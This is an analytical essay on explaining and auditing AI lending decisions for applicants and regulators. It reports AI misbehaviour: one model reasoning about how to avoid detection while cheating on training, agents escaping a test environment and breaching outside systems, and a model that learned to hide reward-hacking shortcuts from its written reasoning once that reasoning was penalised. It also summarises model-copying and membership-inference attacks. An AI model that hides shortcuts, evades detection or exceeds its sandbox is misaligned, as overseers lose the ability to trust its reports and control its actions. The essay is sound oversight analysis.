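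Longer texts are still hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. One response is to average the activity over a whole message before looking for features. In one test, a small model had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about arithmetic, whereas an averaged one picked out wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A judge could identify the right message out of ten 74% of the time from its averaged features, compared with 95% from the ordinary ones.

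Researchers can also turn a model's internal activity into sentences, using a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic says the method showed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task, and has released the code so that others can try it on open models. An applicant could read these sentences, but someone would have to check them, like any other explanation.

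Only the developer can trace a closed frontier model, so requiring a trace for every refusal would be unreasonable today. A developer could still use tracing to investigate a pattern, such as hundreds of complaints about the same product, and then confirm the suspected cause by editing files and running them through the model again.

### Error rates a regulator can rely on

The regulator needs claims about populations, with enough detail to judge how far to trust them. For example, a regulator told that the product wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants also needs the rate for each group and the number of cases each rate is based on.

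Suppose a vendor tests its product on past borrowers who repaid their loans:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers tested | 400 | 60 |
| Wrongly refused | 8 | 3 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| 95% interval | 0.9% to 3.9% | 1% to 14% |

These results don't support a claim by the vendor that the product treats the groups equally or a claim by a critic that it discriminates, because the true rate for group B could be lower than group A's or several times higher. The vendor needs to test many more people from group B. It also needs to say that everyone in the test had already obtained a loan, so the results may not hold for the kind of people lenders used to turn away.

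Vendors may be tempted to report that they tested for a serious fault and never found it. A regulator can work out what such a claim is worth. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials give a limit of about 0.1%. If lenders use the product on a million applications a year, it could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them.

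Even that limit holds only if the trials are independent, resemble the cases the product will meet, and reveal every failure. Running 30 files 100 times each also gives 3,000 trials. But if the product handles each file the same way every time, the vendor has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is about 10%. If the vendor's checks catch only half of all failures, the limit for 3,000 independent trials doubles to 0.2%.

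Searching for unequal treatment raises a different problem, which is false alarms. *Biases in the Blind Spot* compared two versions of every file. If the difference between the versions has no effect, about as many decisions should flip towards approval as towards refusal, so a marked imbalance is evidence of bias. But someone who tests 100 features that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms. To account for this, the paper divided its significance threshold by the number of features tested. A regulator should therefore ask how many comparisons the vendor made, including any it didn't report.

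The form of the test matters too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* compares asking a model to score people from 1 to 5, to make a yes-or-no decision, and to rank them. It also compares obvious tests, where only the name differs, with disguised ones, where the files also differ in other ways. According to its subtitle, these choices can "rival demographic bias" in their effect on the results. A vendor should therefore test its product in the form in which lenders use it, because an even-handed ranking of four applicants is little evidence that a product will be even-handed when it approves or refuses them one at a time.

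All these results hold only for the product as tested. Piernot notes that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn because the developer has updated the model or because the inputs and surrounding software have changed. A quick check after each update will catch only large changes. A vendor testing each version on different files would need about 3,800 files from creditworthy applicants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%. It would usually need fewer if it ran the same files through both versions. Vendors can do this now, provided the developer gives notice of an update and keeps the old version running long enough for the comparison.

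### How much access an auditor needs

A regulator or auditor can do most of this testing without seeing inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors at least be able to send a model large numbers of queries. For more assurance, they might also need access to its weights or internal activity, or permission to retrain it.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what deeper access adds. They trained small networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the audited model they could see, and how many queries they could make.

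For estimates of the gap in average predictions between two groups, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. An authority investigating a lender should therefore ask for more files before asking for the weights.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In another test, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Auditors who saw only the final decisions could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they saw more of the model's internal activity, which is harder to fake consistently.

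The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they ranked a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no view of the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and a view of one layer. Seeing more layers added little.

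These experiments used small classifiers and older language models, so their numbers are not a standard for frontier audits, but the results do suggest a way to negotiate. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer far more queries instead. The auditor might lose little by accepting if the goal is to measure a gap between groups, but should refuse if the goal is to detect a substituted answer.

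In practice, auditors may get much less. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

An auditor with full access to the model would still not see everything it does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and external researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. In lending, those users include loan officers and the applicants they refuse, so an auditor should read complaints as well as test results.

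### When a claim about a model's internals belongs in a file

Suppose a developer tells the regulator that it has examined its model and found that grammar plays no part in loan decisions. The regulator should accept this as evidence only if the developer can provide a causal test, a known miss rate and replication by outsiders.

For the causal test, the developer has to change the part of the model it says matters and show that decisions change as predicted. To support a claim that grammar does not matter, it should also edit the grammar in real files and show that decisions stay the same. But changing the inside of a model can mislead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a case in which an intervention seemed to work only because it activated a pathway the model had not been using. It also warns that researchers often scan many candidate circuits and refine their ideas as they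 go, which makes ordinary statistics too optimistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds that a circuit can score well on the usual tests even when the causal claim about it is false. It argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind such claims, and a regulator could demand the same of developers.

The miss rate is how often a method overlooks a fault that is there. Developers can measure it by planting known faults in models and counting how many their method finds. Suppose a method finds 60% of planted faults and never raises a false alarm, and that one model in ten has a fault of this kind. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the fault falls from 10% to

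(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

Without the miss rate, the regulator cannot tell whether a clean result is evidence that the model has no faults. The rate may also be much higher for faults unlike the planted ones. In the lie-detection task, auditors with the most data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

The evidence is weakest on replication. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would file compatible statements under the AI Act. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard statement by a fixed rule. About half the combinations yielded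 no circuit. Among the 7,561 that did, two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

Agreeing on the most influential setting would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4%. Mahale also drafted simpler statements for the person affected by a decision. Even the simplest, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

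The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they were not worthless. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether frontier models would do better or worse. But Mahale's proposed rule is sensible for a model of any size. Under it, an authority would accept a statement only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses, such as 80% or 95%, supported it. In this study, 41.1% of the analyses supported the most common statement.

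Developers can submit such findings now, without waiting for better methods. They can present a traced circuit as a reason for further tests and give the regulator the results. For now, a test in which 3,000 pairs of files differing only in grammar received the same decision within each pair is better evidence than any circuit diagram.

### What both specifications share

A single archive could support both the applicant's challenge and the regulator's inspection, though they would use it differently. Both need:

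- the exact model version, prompt, documents and settings, kept for as long as a challenge could last, which may be much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs
- an old version of the model that still runs, or a clear warning that the rerun used a new one
- repeated runs, with the counts and the interval as well as the average
- edits to the input that someone chose in advance, including one that should make no difference
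- a separate test of any reason that comes from the model's own account or from a study of its internals
- someone outside the companies who can repeat the work, at a cost that neither an applicant nor a small authority has to bear alone

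## Where serving one reader works against the other

The applicant and the regulator usually need separate documents, though a single archive can serve both. The applicant needs a letter short enough to act on, and the regulator needs a file far too long for her. Some of what the regulator needs could also reveal facts about other borrowers or help a competitor copy the product. Writing separate documents solves part of this problem, but it helps much less when the company writing both would rather nobody found a fault.

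### A short letter and a complete file

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* compares what the AI Act requires of the explanation an applicant can request under Article 86 with what Annex IV requires of the technical file:

| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that influenced the output | Required | Required |
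| Leaves out only irrelevant factors | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required |
| Stays much the same for similar cases | Required | Required |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required |
| Mentions few factors | Required | Not required |
| Gives fine detail | Not required | Required |
| Scope | One decision | The whole system |
| Timing | After the decision | Before any decision |

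Both readers need faithfulness and stability. The differences are in length, scope and timing.

The paper then rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property and divides by 5. It averages the results within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), giving a partial requirement half the weight of a full one, and takes the mean of the three groups as the overall score. For SHAP, this gives

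Article 86: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

Annex IV: (0.87 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.76

SHAP ranks first in both columns. Its faithfulness score is lower for Annex IV because that score includes completeness, on which SHAP got only 3 out of 5.

Anchors, the short-rule method, comes second for Article 86 with a score of 0.68. The paper excludes it from Annex IV because it explains one decision at a time and only after the decision is made. Its second place is odd because it got 5 for brevity but 1, the lowest possible rating, for stability, which the paper lists as a required property. An applicant who bases a complaint on a one-line rule would be badly served if running the tool again produced a different rule. A minimum score for each property would suit her better than an average that lets brevity make up for instability.

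The scores are also expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the paper's three researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They checked that the rankings held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they did not test the ratings in this way. Cutting SHAP's rating for brevity from 3 to 2 would lower its Article 86 score to 0.73, but it would still rank first. Anchors' second place is much less secure, because the next two methods score only about 0.01 lower. None of the ten methods examines a language model's internal workings, so the ranking cannot help anyone decide whether to trace them.

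This conflict is largely avoidable. The paper suggests keeping the SHAP results in the technical file and showing users a simpler list of rules. That works if both documents come from the same analysis and the short one shows how much it omits. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the two reasons in the refusal notice accounted for 5.5 of the 9.5 points added to the applicant's risk score. If the notice had included those figures and offered the rest of the explanation, she would have known that a large part was missing.

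Some applicants will want more detail. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that a technically skilled person, or someone working with a civil society organisation, may be able to use a more detailed account than the average individual. A regulator's file can also be too long, and the same text warns companies against wasting the authority's time by burying information in their documentation. The work of tailoring explanations is harder to avoid. Nannini notes that doing this for every decision may become unmanageable at scale, and describes proposals to give everyone a general account and tailor explanations only for decisions above a set level of risk, which would presumably include loan refusals.

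### Copying the model

Companies often object that explanations could help outsiders copy their models. To copy a model, someone sends it many inputs, records the outputs and trains an imitation on them. Researchers measure the imitation's fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the original.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. In one, the attacker used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy with about 93% fidelity on a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. In another, the attacker received gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. The attacker needed only ten queries to build a copy that recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, whereas an attacker who received only the model's answers needed 1,000. *From Counterfactuals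 to Trees* (2025) reports exact copies of random forests, models that combine many decision trees, with a fidelity of 1.0.

These results do not all show that the explanations were to blame, because a determined attacker can often copy a model without them. Oksuz and colleagues say the right measure is the difference:

added risk = attacker's success with explanations − the same attacker's success without them

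*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for LIME and SHAP on six datasets and five types of model. Knowing which inputs mattered most gave the attacker no systematic advantage over choosing inputs at random. LIME also reveals the ranges into which it sorts a numerical input such as income, and knowing these ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME sets the ranges at the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can work them out. The paper's own attack uses no explanations, and on models with continuous inputs it beat the earlier explanation-guided attack by 7 points.

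Their attacker has advantages, including data like the lender's, knowledge of the type of model, and access to probabilities rather than only decisions. Magara and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other kinds of explanation. They also note that the exact-copy attack needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, which real services rarely offer. Still, a lender that refuses to list its reasons on the ground that a rival could copy its model needs better evidence than the existence of such attacks.

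A refusal letter answers only one query, which is not enough to copy a lending product. A tool that answers people's own questions, as Huang and Grote propose, creates that risk, so the applicant's interest conflicts with the company's. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, but Oksuz and colleagues report that this variety also helps someone make a better copy. If 100 applicants cooperated and asked ten questions each, they could collect the 1,000 answers used in the income study.

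The lender can cap the number of questions an applicant asks and also require that they concern a genuine application. The regulator needs thousands of queries to measure error rates, but its staff have a duty of confidentiality. The applicant and the regulator therefore need different amounts of access, and the lender can provide both.

### Personal data in an explanation

Explanations can also reveal whose records are in a model's training data. Working this out is called membership inference, and it could show that someone had once borrowed from the lender or been a patient at the hospital that trained the model.

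The measured risk varies widely. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on EEG data, recordings of brain activity, from 58% to 77%. In another study, which used home-equity credit data, the attack found 5.13% of the people in the training data with a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10,000 people were in the data and another 10,000 were not, the attack would correctly identify 513 people and wrongly identify 100. It would miss most people in the training data, but the attacker could be fairly confident about those it identified. On some other datasets, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing.

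The applicant's own explanation may be more revealing. In a simple model that adds up its inputs, SHAP calculates

contribution of income = points per £1,000 × (her income − average income), in thousands

Suppose each additional £1,000 of income lowers the risk score by half a point, and the average applicant earns £40,000. Anyone who knows those two numbers and sees that income added 5 points to an applicant's risk score can work out that she earns £30,000. More complicated models do not give such exact answers, but attackers can learn the relationship by submitting inputs of their own. Oksuz and colleagues cite a demonstration of this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In another study, attackers inferred a sensitive characteristic even after the company had removed it from the explanation, because other inputs were correlated with it.

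She already knows her own income, so the report is a risk only if someone else gets hold of it. Kaminski hopes campaign groups will combine what individuals learn, and those groups would have to store the reports as carefully as credit files. Lenders could also leave the exact scores out of the standard letter and supply them on request.

Other people's data pose a harder problem. The expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case wanted CK to receive other people's scores so that she could check her own, but any list that let her verify her score fully would have revealed something about them. An authority can make the comparison for her, as the trade-secret procedure allows, but then she has to trust the authority.

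Adding random noise to explanations makes them less useful to attackers, and in one study it almost eliminated the advantage that counterfactuals gave to someone copying the model. But noise can also make an explanation wrong. If the applicant needs an income of £45,000 and the noisy explanation gives £43,000, she may spend a year raising her income to that level and be refused again. Noise is reasonable in published statistics because it averages out, but in a letter about one decision it protects strangers and the company while the applicant bears the risk of error.

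### Gaming the criteria

People who know the criteria for a decision might change their answers without changing anything that matters. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, public authorities often give this reason for keeping parts of their fraud-detection systems secret. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed attacks involving copying and privacy, so their review doesn't measure how often people game a decision or how much that costs.

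Invented numbers show why a lender might worry. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have a savings account and 540 of those would repay, a rate of 90%. Of the 400 without an account, 280 would repay, or 70%. The lender requires 85%, so it approves people with accounts. It then explains this to everyone it refuses, and 300 of the 400 open an empty account and apply again. If 210 of them would repay, the rate among account holders is now

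(540 + 210) / (600 + 300) ≈ 83%

The account no longer meets the lender's standard, and the 600 original holders may lose out because of an explanation sent to somebody else.

This depends on the criterion being easy to fake. If the lender had said that applicants need lower debts, those who paid off their debts would have become safer borrowers. Applicants also can't easily fake a credit report, because the lender gets it from the agency. A lender that fears gaming could therefore rely less on weak signals such as an empty account. If applicants learned that better grammar raised their chances and asked a chatbot to tidy their letters, the lender would lose only a signal it should not have been using.

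Fraud detection is the difficult case, because a criterion that catches fraudsters may stop working once they know it. But an innocent person can contest a suspicion without learning the rule if she learns which facts the system recorded about her. She might receive a letter saying that her file shows three accounts at her address, when she has one. A regulator could see the rule and test how often it accuses innocent people. She still could not argue that the rule itself is unfair, so the conflict here is partly unavoidable.

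### When the lender chooses the explanation

Separate documents do not solve the problem if the company can choose a misleading explanation for one of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank explaining a refusal knows the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one the customer cannot contest.

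Their argument does not require the bank to lie. An explanation produced after the decision depends on several choices, and the bank makes all of them:

- the explanation method and its settings
- the model, when several are about equally accurate
- the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant

Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual in the German credit data, which describe each applicant by 20 features. All of them were true of the model, and the bank could pick any one. Switching to another model that made the same decision changed the options, and for a typical applicant, fewer than half the counterfactuals still worked. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different.

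The choice of comparison group is easy to see in the simple model above. Suppose that each £1,000 of debt adds 1 point to the risk score, and that the applicant earns £30,000 and owes £8,000:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points from her income | Points from her debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £40,000 | £6,000 | 5 | 2 |
| First-time borrowers | £32,000 | £3,000 | 1 | 5 |

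A lender can truthfully name either income or debt as the main reason for its decision, depending on the comparison it uses. If the applicant's recorded debt includes a stranger's loan, naming income will probably keep her from noticing the error.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. They are right about how to divide responsibility among inputs, but some statements about a model are still true or false. Allowing for random variation, the product either would or would not have approved her without the missed payments. Their results show how much freedom a company has in choosing which true statements to give, but some of those statements may still be better than others. Their experiments cover tabular data and explanations produced after the event, and they know of no research on whether simpler, inherently interpretable models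 hold up better when the two sides have opposed interests.

A regulator with access to the system can avoid most of these problems. Bordt and colleagues argue that once a regulator can submit its own cases, it should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. In such a test, the company doesn't choose the files, the comparison group or the question. Bordt and colleagues add that inspecting the source code and training data could reveal more, but it takes a lot of staff time and still would not identify one correct explanation.

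The regulator also has more than one chance. A bank may deal with a particular applicant once, so it loses little if she never trusts it again. It will deal with the regulator for years. Suppose that 5% of its letters give a reason the product did not use, and that the regulator can recognise such a letter by rerunning the file. If it checks 60 letters at random, the chance that it finds at least one is

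1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The applicant has one letter and usually no way to run the product.

Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless once an examiner has access to the model. A letter commits the lender to a particular reason, which the regulator can test, and the applicant can recognise a factual error that no number of queries would expose. But she should not have to rely on the lender's choice of explanation. A regulator could require lenders to fix the method, the comparison group and the rule for selecting counterfactuals before making any decisions. Lenders would still favour methods that suited them, but they could no longer switch methods whenever an applicant's case was difficult to justify.

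The clash of interests is unavoidable, so somebody other than the lender needs to do the checking, and a second document from the lender can't replace that check.

### Making a model's reasoning presentable

Developers of frontier models may be tempted to train them to write reasoning that looks better, which can make the reasoning less informative for the people who use it to monitor the model. Older credit models did not have this conflict.

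Google ran into this by accident. During training, a developer rewards a model for good results, and the model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

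| Change during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

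In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before after Google hid the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and was not part of any production model. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose a law entitled every refused applicant to the model's full reasoning. In the loan example, the reasoning might describe the applicant's covering letter as careless, which would embarrass the lender and help her show that grammar had counted against her. The lender would complain to the vendor, and the vendor to the developer, whose easiest response would be to train the model to stop writing such remarks. Google's experience suggests that the model might then go on penalising clumsy letters without saying so. The applicant and the regulator would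 both see politer reasoning that contained less evidence of the penalty.

Developers have often responded by separating what users see from what the developer keeps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and kept the full reasoning to itself. It said it wanted to monitor the reasoning, which meant not training the model to make it follow company policy or please users. It did not want users to see that unfiltered text, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With Claude 4, three months later, it began using a smaller model to condense long passages, and customers who needed the full text could ask for access.

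Monitoring and competitive advantage deserve different weight as grounds for hiding a model's reasoning. Monitoring is a reason to keep the reasoning out of training, and it justifies hiding the text only to the extent that readers' reactions would create pressure to clean it up. Competitive advantage is a reason to hide the text even if showing it would do no harm, since a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. A regulator could accept either ground for withholding the full text from the public, but neither justifies withholding it from the regulator.

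Summaries put the applicant at a disadvantage because another model has decided what to leave out. She might read that the product "considered the application as a whole" when much of the reasoning was about her spelling. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so the reasoning users don't see may well be more useful than the text they do. An authority could check a sample of summaries against the full reasoning and count how often they omit a factor that reruns show affected the decision.

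Reasoning hidden from users stays informative only if the developer also avoids grading it during training, and the accident at Google shows that a policy against penalising reasoning does not always prevent this. An auditor would need to see training records to check whether the reasoning was graded. The auditor could also ask how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning when told to, since a model that does this easily may be able to leave out revealing information. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

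Two documents can therefore resolve most of this conflict, provided the full reasoning is kept and someone independent can read it. In a dispute, the lender could get the reasoning from the vendor or developer and give it to the authority, or to an expert who acts for the applicant and agrees to keep it confidential. The expert could have anything suspicious tested and tell the applicant the result, though she would still not read the reasoning herself.
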